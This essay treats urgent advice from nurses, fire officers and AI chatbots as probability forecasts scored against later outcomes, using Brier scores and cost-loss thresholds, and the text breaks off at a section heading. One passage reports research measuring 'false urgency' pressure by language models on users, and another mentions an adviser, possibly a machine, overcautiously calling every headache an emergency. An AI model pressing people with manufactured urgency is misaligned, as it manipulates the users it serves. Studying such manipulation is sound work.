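# Scoring urgent recommendations as probability forecasts against later outcomes

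## What does an urgent recommendation predict?

An urgent recommendation is advice to act at once. Nurses on telephone advice lines and fire officers give such advice, and AI chatbots now do too when people describe their symptoms. The advice implies a forecast, seldom stated, that some harm is likely enough and close enough to justify acting immediately. Meteorologists have long graded forecasts by writing them down and comparing them with what happened, and in principle anyone can grade urgent advice the same way. This is harder than grading a rain forecast because serious harms are rare, so evidence about an adviser accumulates slowly, and because a warning that people heed can prevent the harm it forecast.

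A nurse who tells a caller with chest pain, "Go to the emergency department now," is giving an instruction, which is neither true nor false. It can be restated as a prediction with a probability (the figure here is invented): "If you stay at home, there is a 20% chance that you will die or need intensive care within 72 hours." Events could also contradict a prediction that the caller will certainly die or need intensive care, but hardly any nurse would assert that, because she sends in many callers knowing that most of them will turn out to have something harmless. She believes the risk is too high to wait and see.

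An urgent recommendation implies a probability forecast, called an urgency claim, even if nobody writes it down. Advice to act now is good when that probability exceeds the action threshold, the probability above which acting at once has a lower expected loss than waiting.

### Three assertions in one instruction

The nurse's sentence contains three claims: a harm will occur within some period (the window), it will occur if nobody acts on the warning, and acting later will do less good than acting now.

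Harm can be probable even when the advice to act now is wrong. A patient with an incurable illness may be very likely to die within the year, but there is no reason to hurry if no treatment would change that. A slow-growing tumour may kill the patient if nobody ever operates, but an operation next month would do as much good as one tonight. Some medical definitions of urgency therefore focus on the harm caused by delay. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey of hand surgeons, used the Stanford guidelines for its questions. These guidelines count an operation as urgent when the physician judges that delay would harm the patient.

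A later record can directly show only whether the harm occurred. Suppose the caller goes to hospital, doctors find a blocked coronary artery and open it, and she goes home four days later. Her file shows that she neither died nor entered intensive care within 72 hours, but not what would have happened had she stayed at home. If she instead ignores the nurse, the file does bear on the no-action condition, but it doesn't show how much treatment that evening would have helped, or therefore how much the delay harmed her. A patient can go now, go tomorrow or stay at home, and her file can show the outcome of only the course she takes.

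The no-action risk, r₀, is the probability of the harm within the window if nobody acts on the warning. The risks if the person acts at once or after a delay are r(now) and r(later). "Go now" implies that r₀ is high and that r(later) is greater than r(now). A hospital's files show only how often harm occurred among a mix of people who followed the advice and people who didn't. Support for the two claims has to come from other evidence, such as outcomes among similar people who acted differently.

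### Writing the claim so that someone can check it

A checkable urgency claim must specify five things in advance: the harm, its severity, the time window, the action or inaction that the forecast assumes, and the source for checking the outcome later. The table specifies these for the caller and for an industrial fire, using illustrative details. The fire is an example from *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a technical standard for public warnings maintained by the standards body OASIS. In the example, an incident commander at a fire that could cause a major explosion orders everyone within half a mile to leave.

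| | Caller with chest pain | Industrial fire |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death or admission to intensive care | Explosion at the burning plant |
| Severity | Threat to one life | Blast strong enough to kill people half a mile away |
| Window | 72 hours from the call | One hour from the alert |
| Assumed action | The caller stays at home without treatment | Crews fight the fire as planned; nobody evacuates |
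| Source of the outcome | Hospital and death records | The fire service's incident report |

Once these cells are full, only the forecast probability is missing. Adding it produces a statement that someone can score, such as "There is a 20% chance that this caller, left untreated at home, will die or enter intensive care within 72 hours, according to hospital and death records" or "There is a 60% chance that this plant will explode within the hour."

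Whether the forecast can be scored depends heavily on which harm it names. Evacuating the neighbourhood moves people but doesn't change the burning plant, so the incident report can show whether the explosion happened even if everyone obeyed. If the commander had forecast deaths among residents, a successful evacuation would have removed the evidence of whether the forecast was right. The chest-pain case has this problem because the treatment acts on the harm itself.

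Naming the source of the outcome in advance also guards against bias, because a person who knows that the nurse called a case urgent may read an ambiguous file as an emergency. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) studied language models that sort emergency patients by priority at a Hong Kong hospital. The people who judged outcomes did not know the urgency levels that nurses or models had assigned. Each safety event also had its own time window: an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 72 hours of admission to a ward, a return visit within 72 hours that ends in an unplanned admission, or death within seven days.

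Outside medicine, the alerting standard goes partway towards such a template. It requires senders to code urgency, severity and certainty separately, so how bad an event would be is kept separate from how probable it is. "Likely" means a probability above roughly 50%, but "Possible" covers everything from about 50% down to nearly nothing. Warnings of rare disasters will mostly fall in that lower band, where a one in three chance and a one in a hundred chance get the same code. The urgency codes also give times for the response rather than the event. "Expected", for example, means that people should respond within the next hour. The event's expected onset has its own field, but OASIS makes both that field and the alert's expiry time optional. Because senders can also code urgency, severity and certainty as "Unknown", they can issue a valid alert that no later event could contradict.

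Stating a time may help the person who receives the advice as well as the person who grades it. In interviews at two Chinese health examination centres, *Making non-emergent abnormal results actionable* (2026) found that participants could act more readily on explanations that included a time limit. One woman whose nurse had written down when to repeat a blood test called it "a task, not a fear". These were not emergencies, and interviews with a few dozen people cannot establish how people in general react. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that a precise window would make advice harder to follow.

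### "Urgent", "soon" and "immediately"

Most urgent advice doesn't fit the template because it lacks a clear time window. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, observed that words such as "soon" and "just" don't set clear limits on the interval they describe, and that listeners use context to narrow it. For example, "just" means minutes ago when someone has just smoked a cigarette, but it may mean weeks ago when someone has just married. This works well enough between people who share the context, but it works badly for scoring because an adviser who said "soon" can always claim after an uneventful month that the harm is still coming.

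Professional vocabulary is not much tighter. Surgeons use "urgent" constantly, and its meaning depends on whose definition they follow:

- In Britain the National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death, in *The NCEPOD Classification of Intervention*, in force since December 2004, sets urgent operations normally within hours of the decision to operate.
- The Japanese heart-surgery database behind *Mitral valve surgery for ischemic papillary muscle rupture* allows 24 hours.
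- Two Italian hospitals allowed 72 hours in *Emergency robotic surgery*, and kept 24 hours for "emergency".
- The Stanford guidelines speak of a threat to life, limb or organ within 30 days.

In Hong Kong's emergency departments, "urgent" means within 30 minutes, while a 30-day definition allows 1,440 times as long. Some definitions measure the wait for treatment and one measures how soon the danger is expected, but a patient who hears only "urgent" can't tell which applies. "Immediate" is also ambiguous. The British classification defines it as within minutes of the decision, but figures from the Royal College of Anaesthetists use a two-hour limit for the same category, which 71% of 1,994 patients met.

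The remedy is to replace an adjective such as "urgent" with a number. *World society of emergency surgery study group initiative* finds that "prompt", "early", "expeditious" and similar terms are common in surgery but have no agreed times attached to them. It proposes that experts set an ideal time to surgery for each condition and that hospitals divide the actual time by the ideal time, so that a ratio above 1 means a delay.

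Nurses in Hong Kong's public hospitals sort arriving patients into five triage categories by how soon they need care. Each category has a target time to treatment, which Wong and Wong list, and the Hong Kong Government (2024) published provisional average waits for 2023.

| Category | Target (minutes) | Average wait, 2023 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | 0 | 0 |
| 2, emergency | 10 | 8 |
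| 3, urgent | 30 | 28 |
| 4, semi-urgent | 120 | 168 |
| 5, non-urgent | 180 | 197 |

A scale like this is more precise than "soon", because two nurses who both write "category 3" mean the same 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes are a target for the hospital, not the window of a forecast. The Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Accident and emergency services of public hospitals*, a written reply of December 2016, described a pledge to treat 90% of urgent patients within 30 minutes; hospitals managed 91% in 2011–12 and 78% in 2015–16. The Star's *Hong Kong A&E wards aim to cut wait times for urgent patients* (2025) gives 76.6% for 2024. These percentages measure staffing and crowding, not how many of the patients who waited longer came to harm or how many would have come to harm at home. The category 2 target, which the Health Bureau put at 15 minutes and Wong and Wong put at 10, is likewise a commitment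 by the service. To turn category 3 into a forecast, someone would have to add a harm and a probability, such as the percentage of these patients who will die or need intensive care if left untreated for a given number of hours.

### Grading a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. One outcome cannot show whether the forecast was right or wrong, so judging forecasts requires many of them. If the nurse gives 20% and the caller is fine, she expected that outcome in four out of five such calls.

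The starting point is the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs among all cases of the kind in question. If 1,000 people call with chest pain, none of them acts on any advice, and 50 die or need intensive care within 72 hours, the base rate is 5%. It would be higher if the window were a month or if any hospital admission counted as harm, which is another reason to define the harm and the window beforehand.

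Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A nurse is calibrated if about 20% of the callers she assigns a 20% risk suffer the harm, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. Calibration alone has limited value, since a nurse who tells all of the 1,000 callers "5%" is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone decide who should go in.

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a statistical paper on evaluating forecasts of extreme events, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that such a rule needs to be proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected penalty. The best-known example for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared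 difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose the true risk is 20%. A nurse who reports 0.2 pays (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the harm occurs and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not, so her expected penalty is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

A colleague who wants to be sure that the caller takes it seriously reports 0.8. The colleague's expected penalty is

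0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52.

The gap follows from the general formula for the expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true risk and q is the reported risk. The first term, here 0.16, reflects unavoidable uncertainty. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which grows with the square of the exaggeration and here equals the gap, 0.6² = 0.36. Understating the risk adds the same penalty as overstating it by the same amount.

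Some plausible rules can reward dishonest forecasts. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, an honest forecast of 0.2 would receive an average penalty of 0.32, while a forecast of 0 would receive an average penalty of only 0.2. An adviser scored this way would do best to tell a patient with a one-in-five chance of dying that there was no danger.

The Brier score also rewards telling higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. Suppose a more discerning nurse gives 20% to 200 callers in the imagined group, of whom 40 come to harm, and 1.25% to the other 800, of whom 10 do. Her average penalty is about 0.042. The colleague who gives every caller 5% is just as well calibrated but has an average penalty of 0.0475. The difference looks small because most callers come to no harm, and both nurses receive low penalties for them.

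All this assumes that someone scores every forecast, including those for callers who come to no harm. Among the one in five callers who do come to harm, the exaggerating nurse's penalty is 0.04 and the honest nurse's is 0.64, so an inquiry that reviewed only those cases would conclude that the exaggerating nurse was the better judge. Lerch and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation that compared a forecaster who had the best available information with one who added the same large amount to every prediction. Over 10,000 cases, the informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the other's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the informed forecaster did worse, with an average error of 1.35 against 1.16. The public also tends to judge forecasters only after disasters, which gives them a reason to always predict one. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed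 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists over their failure to warn the public, and their acquittal became final only in 2015.

### Warranted and manufactured urgency

Urgency is warranted when the evidence available at the time supports it, and manufactured when it goes beyond what the speaker's evidence supports, whatever the motive. A salesman who invents a deadline manufactures urgency, and so does an adviser, human or machine, who calls every headache an emergency out of caution.

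Both kinds use the same words. Suppose two advisers each tell 500 people to go to hospital now. The first adviser's listeners have an average 20% risk of harm if they do nothing, and the second's have an average risk of 1%. Listeners hear identical sentences in an identical tone, and usually cannot inspect the evidence behind them. If nobody acted on the advice, about 100 people in the first group and about five in the second would come to harm. Counting those outcomes would make the difference plain, but without a count listeners have only the tone to go on. If an adviser also sets no time limit for the predicted harm, the prediction can never be shown to be wrong.

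Current tests of manipulation by language models mostly rely on tone and context. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 13,000 short conversations with a simulated user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, including "False Urgency". The rule for scoring false urgency depends on wording such as "must act immediately". Judges also saw the model's written reasoning, which can expose false urgency when the model notes that there is no hurry and then presses the user anyway. But a model can press the user without writing such a note. Because the situations are invented, there are also no later outcomes to show whether the deadline was real.

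Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, went further by testing a Google model in conversation with human participants, with 10,101 people taking part across nine studies. They count a cue of "false urgency or scarcity", defined by pressure and a limited timeframe, and measure changes in what participants believed and did. Those measures can't distinguish a person moved by a true deadline from one moved by a false deadline. Akbulut and colleagues separate manipulation from rational persuasion by whether the speaker offers relevant facts and sound reasons or bypasses the listener's reasoning. That distinction is sensible, but for urgency it depends on whether the danger is in fact near, which can't be determined from the wording or the listener's reaction.

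### Expert labels and outcome labels

Either an expert label or an outcome label can supply the missing standard. An expert label is an urgency level that human judges assign based on the information available at the time. An outcome label is an urgency level or an event that someone assigns based on what the record later shows happened.

Much of the work on AI advice uses expert labels because they can be collected quickly, without waiting for outcomes. In *Assessing retina-specific ophthalmic counseling generated by an early public large language model*, physicians rated the urgency of written eye-disease cases and the urgency conveyed by the model's advice. For cases with a median rating of 5, they rated the advice only 4. By the physicians' standard, the advice understated the urgency of the most pressing cases, but the ratings cannot establish whether that standard was right.

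Urgency ratings also depend on who makes them. *Low agreement among patients and clinicians about urgency and safety to wait*, a survey of after-hours primary care, found that clinicians disagreed with 31.5% of the patients who felt their problem was urgent and 17% of those who felt it was not. The disagreement alone does not show who was right about any particular patient, though clinicians have the training and most people would side with them.

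Wong and Wong used both kinds of label on the same patients. For the expert label, two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience each read only what was known at triage, and a third settled their disagreements. For the outcome label, assessors sorted patients into three tiers by what happened later. The top tier was life-threatening illness, the middle was hospitalisation or substantial acute treatment, and the bottom was none of these. They needed the outcome label because, they write, there is "no universally accepted gold standard" for how urgent a patient is on arrival.

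The two labels can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. If experts rightly mark 100 patients as urgent because each has a 20% risk, about 80 of them will have uneventful records even if nobody treats them. Later information can also reveal danger in a case that seemed non-urgent, as when a patient comes in for a repeat prescription for a familiar headache and the clinician discovers dangerously high blood pressure. Effective treatment prevents harms that the experts correctly foresaw. Some recorded outcomes also depend on clinicians' judgments. A hospital admission counts towards a higher outcome tier, but a doctor decided to admit the patient, quite possibly because the patient had seemed urgent on arrival.

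For a single patient, the expert label is usually a better guide than the outcome to whether urgency was warranted, because that depends on the evidence available at the time. A patient can turn out fine even when the warning was justified. However, expert labels can't reveal errors that the experts share. If every triage nurse in a city overestimates the danger of chest pain in healthy twenty-year-olds, a label based on their consensus will contain the same error, and detecting it will require counting what happened to those patients.

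## What probability does "act now" imply?

The nurse doesn't state a probability when she tells the caller with chest pain to go to hospital. But going to hospital takes time and money, which is justified only if the danger is great enough, so her advice implies a minimum probability that she could reasonably have in mind. Meteorologists calculate this minimum with the cost-loss model.

### The cost-loss rule

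The model contains one decision and one uncertain event. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and it prevents the damage completely. If nobody acts and the event happens, the loss is L. When the event has probability p, acting costs C and not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. If C exceeds L, protection costs more than the damage and no probability justifies it.

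*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Answering his cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. If a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, they lose $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that his real mistake may have been to overestimate their rationality.

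Acting often prevents only part of the loss. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold for that case as C/(L + C − M), where M is the total loss, including the cost of acting, if the event happens despite the action. The denominator is the damage that acting averts. If acting costs 500 and averts 6,000 of a 10,000 loss, M is 4,500 and the threshold rises from 5% to 8.3%. When acting averts nothing, as with the incurable illness, no probability is high enough to justify acting.

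Roulston and Smith cite a 1922 work by Ångström among the early uses of cost-loss reasoning for weather forecasts. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) cites Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) for the classical model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this reasoning to decide which answers to send for review before release. If an answer has a 30% chance of containing a fault, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

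Pauker and Kassirer developed a version of this rule for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as how much better off a patient with the disease is when treated, and H as how much worse off a patient without the disease is when treated. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), so a benefit 19 times the harm gives a threshold of 5%. This threshold is equivalent to C/L, because treating a healthy patient wastes C, so H = C, and treating a sick patient avoids L but incurs C, so B = L − C.

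Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the rule for conditions defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. Urgency claims have this form because they name an event. The threshold is then the treatment's risk of harm divided by the fraction of events it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots (figures again invented), the threshold would be a 2.5% risk of a clot, or 5% for a patient who minded a bleed twice as much as a clot. They also report that doctors have not widely used the original model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. Real advisers may not follow the rule, so we should be cautious about inferring their beliefs from their advice.

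### Acting now instead of later

Suppose a householder rings a plumber at eleven at night about a damp patch spreading under a pipe. The plumber will have to come anyway. A morning visit costs £150 and a night call-out £650, so coming tonight costs £500 more. If the pipe bursts before morning, it will do £10,000 of damage that the night visit would have averted. Coming tonight is cheaper on average when

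p × £10,000 > £500,

which means when the chance of a burst before morning is above 5%. In general, the threshold for acting now is the extra cost of acting now divided by the extra loss from waiting. The £150 drops out because the householder pays it either way.

The choice between acting tonight and booking a morning visit depends on the probability of a burst tonight. A corroded pipe might have a 60% chance of bursting within the month but only a 1% chance of bursting before morning, in which case its owner should book the morning visit. The window of an urgency claim should therefore end when the later action would take place. Within that window, waiting has the same effect as doing nothing, so r(later) equals the no-action risk r₀. If the window is longer, the adviser has to multiply the loss by the difference between r(later) and r(now) instead.

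Waiting can also bring information, such as whether the damp patch has stopped spreading by midnight. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to cover this. Its example is the organiser of a Saturday event, who can cancel for less on Thursday than on Friday, when the weather forecast will be better. Suppose cancelling costs 2,000 on Thursday and 3,000 on Friday, bad weather costs 10,000, and Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of bad weather. The simple threshold is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, so by that threshold the organiser should cancel on Thursday.

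Now suppose that Friday's forecast has a one-in-four chance of putting the risk at 90% and a three-in-four chance of putting it at 10%. The organiser who waits will cancel in the first case and go ahead in the second, at an average cost of

0.25 × 3,000 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,500.

That is less than 2,000, so waiting is better even though the risk is well above the simple threshold. Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts and found that it generally led to better decisions than three simpler strategies, though the best of those three beat it at some settings. Emergency managers face the same trade-off before tropical storms. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* points out that forecasts improve as a storm approaches, so managers who can prepare faster can decide later, with better information.

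Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease, because a doctor can test before treating. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, between the two the doctor tests first, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. An adviser who says "act now" is claiming that the probability is above the upper threshold, and so that nothing the listener could soon find out would be worth the delay.

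### Ninety-five unnecessary call-outs in a hundred

Suppose the plumber recommends a night visit for 100 pipes, each with a risk just above 5%. About 95 of them would have held until morning. The visits cost £50,000 extra and prevent about five floods, which would have done £50,000 of damage, so the householders roughly break even. At a risk of 6% they save £10,000 overall, although 94 of the 100 visits were unnecessary.

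So 95 false alarms in 100 can be the record of an adviser who gave sound advice every time. It can't be taken as proof of scaremongering. Nor does a high false-alarm count excuse everything: if each pipe had a risk of 0.5%, the householders would have paid the same £50,000 to avert about £5,000 of damage, and 99 or 100 of the pipes would have held. (This assumes that someone can tell which pipes would have held.)

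Advice that is right more often can leave the people who follow it much worse off. A plumber who looks at 100 pipes, each with a 20% risk of bursting before morning, and tells every owner "it will probably last until morning" is right about 80 times. His customers save £50,000 in call-out charges but lose about £200,000 to floods.

### What the recommendation leaves open

Someone who hears "act now" learns, at most, that the adviser puts the probability above some threshold. Risks of 6% and 90% can produce the same advice, and advisers seldom state their threshold. A plumber who expects a flood to ruin £10,000 worth of flooring has a threshold of 5%, while one who expects £2,000 of damage to a tiled cellar has a threshold of 25%. The two could agree on the probability of a flood and still give opposite advice.

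People who receive the same advice also differ in what protection costs them and what they would lose without it. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that when the forecast probability of rain is 10%, users whose cost-loss ratio is below 10% should protect themselves and the others should not. Whoever issues a single warning to everyone makes that choice for all of them. Advisers may also consider the consequences for themselves. A nurse who would face an inquiry after a missed heart attack, but no complaint after an unnecessary trip, has a reason to send in callers who would do better to stay at home.

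Some advisers may hold back warnings that the cost-loss rule favours because they worry about being ignored. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people comply when the warning threshold is lower. In their simplest version, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so warnings issued at 30% get 30% compliance. When acting costs very little compared with the loss, the ordinary rule puts the threshold near zero, but this version puts it at about 58%. That is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. The match is suggestive at best, because Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for convenience and say that the real relationship is poorly understood. Taggart and colleagues also cite a later study by LeClerc and Joslyn in which false alarms damaged trust only moderately. Still, a forecaster with a 60% threshold could think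 that protection is expensive, or could think that it is cheap but expect people to stop listening if the threshold were lower.

### Average risk and marginal risk

An adviser's threshold for warning can't be inferred from how often harm follows the warnings. If harm follows 28% of them when nobody acts, the adviser's threshold isn't necessarily about 28%, and the two invented advisers in the table show why.

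| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk cases warned | 50% of warnings, at 6% risk | 40% of warnings, at 2% risk |
| Higher-risk cases warned | 50% of warnings, at 50% risk | 60% of warnings, at 50% risk |
| Average harm rate among warnings | 28% | 30.8% |

B is less restrained than A, even though B's warnings come true more often, because B warns people whose risk is only 2%. If the threshold should be 5%, as it was for the pipe, all of A's warnings are sound, but 40% of B's are not. B has the higher average because B's cases include more obvious emergencies. Similarly, a nurse on a heart clinic's phone line will have a higher average than a nurse on a general line, even if both use the same threshold.

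The threshold is the lowest probability that justifies a warning, but the overall share of false alarms depends mainly on the warnings given above that minimum. Roulston and Smith calculate this share for a forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share is (1 − t)/2, where t is the threshold, so a threshold of 10% gives 45% false alarms. The shepherd would reach 90% false alarms only if he gave nearly all his warnings at the minimum risk.

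If an adviser judges risks correctly and warns only when the risk is above a threshold, the average risk among warned cases must also be above that threshold. The average therefore sets an upper limit on the threshold, which is 28% for A and 30.8% for B.

### Estimating the threshold from past warnings

Most records contain only the warnings and the harms. If they also included the adviser's probability for each case, anyone could find the threshold by looking for the level at which the warnings begin. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compare two ways of estimating an unstated threshold from counts of warnings and harms.

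One way to estimate the threshold is from the ratio of false alarms to misses. Missing a burst pipe wastes £9,500, the £10,000 of damage less the £500 that protection would have cost anyway, and a false alarm wastes £500. Because a miss is 19 times as bad, one might expect a sensible plumber to accept 19 false alarms for every miss. On that reasoning, the threshold estimated from a plumber's record would be the number of misses divided by the total number of misses and false alarms.

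This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an adviser knows that 100 of 1,000 cases have a 60% risk and the other 900 have a 10% risk, and warns when the risk is above 50%. Of the 100 warnings, 60 are followed by harm and 40 are false alarms. Of the 900 cases without a warning, 90 are misses. The estimate is 90/130, or 69%, which is higher than the risk in any of the cases. Taggart and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they simulated 20 million perfectly calibrated forecasts. The bias was worst when the event was rare, the forecasts were imprecise and the true threshold was high.

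The other way comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that the adviser sees evidence of varying strength and warns whenever it passes a cut-off. Strong evidence is more common in cases that end in harm. The method assumes that the strength of evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among harmful cases and another of the same width among harmless ones. The share of harmful cases that drew a warning locates the cut-off on the first curve, and the share of harmless cases that drew one locates it on the second. Dividing the height of the first curve at the cut-off by the height of the second gives a ratio that measures how strongly borderline evidence points towards harm. Multiplying that ratio by the overall odds of harm gives the odds of harm in a borderline case, which is where the adviser's threshold lies.

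In the record of 1,000 cases, the adviser warned about 60 of the 150 harms (40%) and 40 of the 850 harmless cases (4.7%). The ratio of the assumed curves' heights is about 3.9. Multiplying it by the overall odds of 150 to 850, or 0.18, gives marginal odds of about 0.69 and an estimated threshold of 41%, which is closer to the true 50%. But no case had a risk between 10% and 60%, so any threshold in that gap would have produced the same record. The estimate's apparent precision comes entirely from the assumed curves.

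In the simulations, this second estimate was generally more reliable than the first, particularly for rare events. But the simulated quantities were themselves normally distributed, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The method gave estimates of 25% and 11% for two sets of Australian rainfall warnings, both produced with a 25% threshold, though Taggart and colleagues note that neither system was perfectly calibrated. Both methods also assume that the adviser has a single threshold, but a sensible warning service could require a higher probability for an early warning than for a late one, because people dislike warnings that are later withdrawn.

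Forecasts of a quantity raise a similar problem. An economist who predicts 2% growth may be reporting the mean of the possible outcomes, their median, or a deliberately cautious figure. Statisticians call the rule for choosing that number a directive, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) discusses scoring measures that match the forecaster's directive. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, estimate the directive when nobody has stated it. If a forecaster always reports a level that the outcome has a 60% chance of falling below, outcomes should fall below the forecasts about 60% of the time, whatever the forecaster knew at the time.

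They applied this to 176 quarterly growth forecasts by the US Federal Reserve from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made late in the preceding quarter behaved like a steady 59th percentile, slightly above the median. For forecasts made earlier in that quarter, the estimated percentile rose with the predicted growth, from about the 46th when the Fed predicted no growth to about the 63rd when it predicted 4%. Rainfall forecasts for London also tended toward higher percentiles when heavy rain was coming. An adviser who says "you have two hours" is making a forecast of this type. If harm arrived within the stated time in only 5% of untreated cases, the two hours would be a cautious limit rather than a typical delay.

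Schmidt and colleagues also show that forecasts and outcomes cannot reveal the forecaster's full view of costs, because many sets of costs lead to the same forecasts. Their method doesn't yet cover warnings that come in categories, and Taggart and colleagues say they would welcome an extension that does.

### Is advice a forecast at all?

An adviser might reject this whole exercise. "I told her to go to hospital," the nurse could say. "I never said anything about 5%."

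She might add that she was taking a precaution, because she doesn't think the caller is having a heart attack but finds the possibility too terrible to ignore. This suggests a low threshold rather than no threshold. Under the cost-loss rule, a small probability is enough to justify acting when the loss is enormous compared with the cost, although very small probabilities bring difficulties of their own. Someone who fears disaster more than an average of gains and losses would justify can put more weight on L, which lowers the threshold further. But the nurse can't act on possibility alone. Almost any chest pain could be a heart attack, so she would have to send in every caller, and if she lets some stay at home, she is applying a threshold.

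A deeper objection comes from the philosophical literature on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, "this is urgent" combines a judgement about the facts with a judgement about which error is worse, so it can't be scored as a plain forecast.

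Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. A doctor treating a child and a vet treating a monkey can use the same probability that a vaccine is safe, even though no single verdict would suit them both. Roulston and Smith reach much the same conclusion about the weather. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, which again raises the question of how much evidence is sufficient. Heather Douglas later argued, using studies of dioxin in rats, that value judgements enter even earlier, when researchers decide whether an ambiguous tissue sample counts as a tumour.

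Rudner and Douglas seem right that values can't be removed completely. In grading urgent advice, however, the largest value judgement is how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and an adviser can state this openly as the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. Douglas's point applies more strongly to the outcome record, where someone has to decide whether a borderline file counts as harm.

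Decisions don't always need an exact probability, which is one reply to the further objection that the nurse has none in mind and may feel only that the risk is somewhere between 2% and 15%. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* considers a client who can bet at odds that don't correspond to any consistent set of probabilities. Suppose insurance against the event costs q per unit of loss covered, and a client who acts is still worse off if the event happens than if it doesn't. The client should then act when q exceeds C/(L + C − M), which is the earlier threshold applied to a price instead of a probability.

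If the nurse accepts a 5% threshold and says "go", at least part of the range of risks she considers plausible must lie above 5%. Whether the whole range has to lie above 5% depends on how cautious she is. Her advice therefore commits her to a range that can be checked against outcomes. If she sent in 1,000 callers who each had a risk above 5%, more than 50 of them on average would have come to harm had they all stayed at home. If the true figure were 10, many of those callers must have been below her threshold. Her advice to stay at home can be checked too, because the harm rate among callers who received it should be below 5%.

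The adviser has to state the costs before the event. Otherwise, she can defend any number of false alarms by saying afterwards that the loss would have been unthinkable. If she treats the loss as unlimited, the probability threshold for acting falls to zero, and her advice then implies nothing about how likely the event is.

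## How is an urgency level scored once the outcome is known?

"Go now" doesn't state a probability, so a scorer can't calculate its Brier score directly. But it implies that the risk is above the threshold for acting, while "you can wait" implies that the risk is below it. If the scorer sets that threshold beforehand, the outcome shows whether the adviser made a mistake and which kind, and the scorer can penalize each kind differently.

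### Penalties for misses and false alarms

The burst pipe shows how large the penalties should be. With an action threshold of 5%, a miss wasted £9,500 and a false alarm wasted £500. Dividing both by £10,000 gives penalties of 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1.

| Advice | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0 |

Taggart and colleagues write the penalty for a miss as α, which they call the risk parameter, and the penalty for a false alarm as 1 − α. The action threshold is then also 1 − α.

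If an adviser puts the risk at p, her expected penalty is (1 − p)(1 − α) for saying "act now" and pα for saying "wait". "Act now" has the lower expected penalty when p is above 1 − α. With α = 0.95 and a 20% risk, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "act now" and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for "wait". She therefore minimises her expected penalty by giving the advice that matches her own estimate, as under a proper scoring rule.

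Suppose the 1,000 imagined callers with chest pain all stay at home, whatever the nurse says. The more discerning nurse tells the 200 callers with a 20% risk to go in and the 800 with a 1.25% risk to wait. Her 160 false alarms add 8 to her penalty and her 10 misses add 9.5, for a total of 17.5. A nurse who sends everyone in has 950 false alarms, and one who sends nobody in has 50 misses. Both get a penalty of 47.5, because the base rate in this group equals the threshold.

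### Scales with several levels

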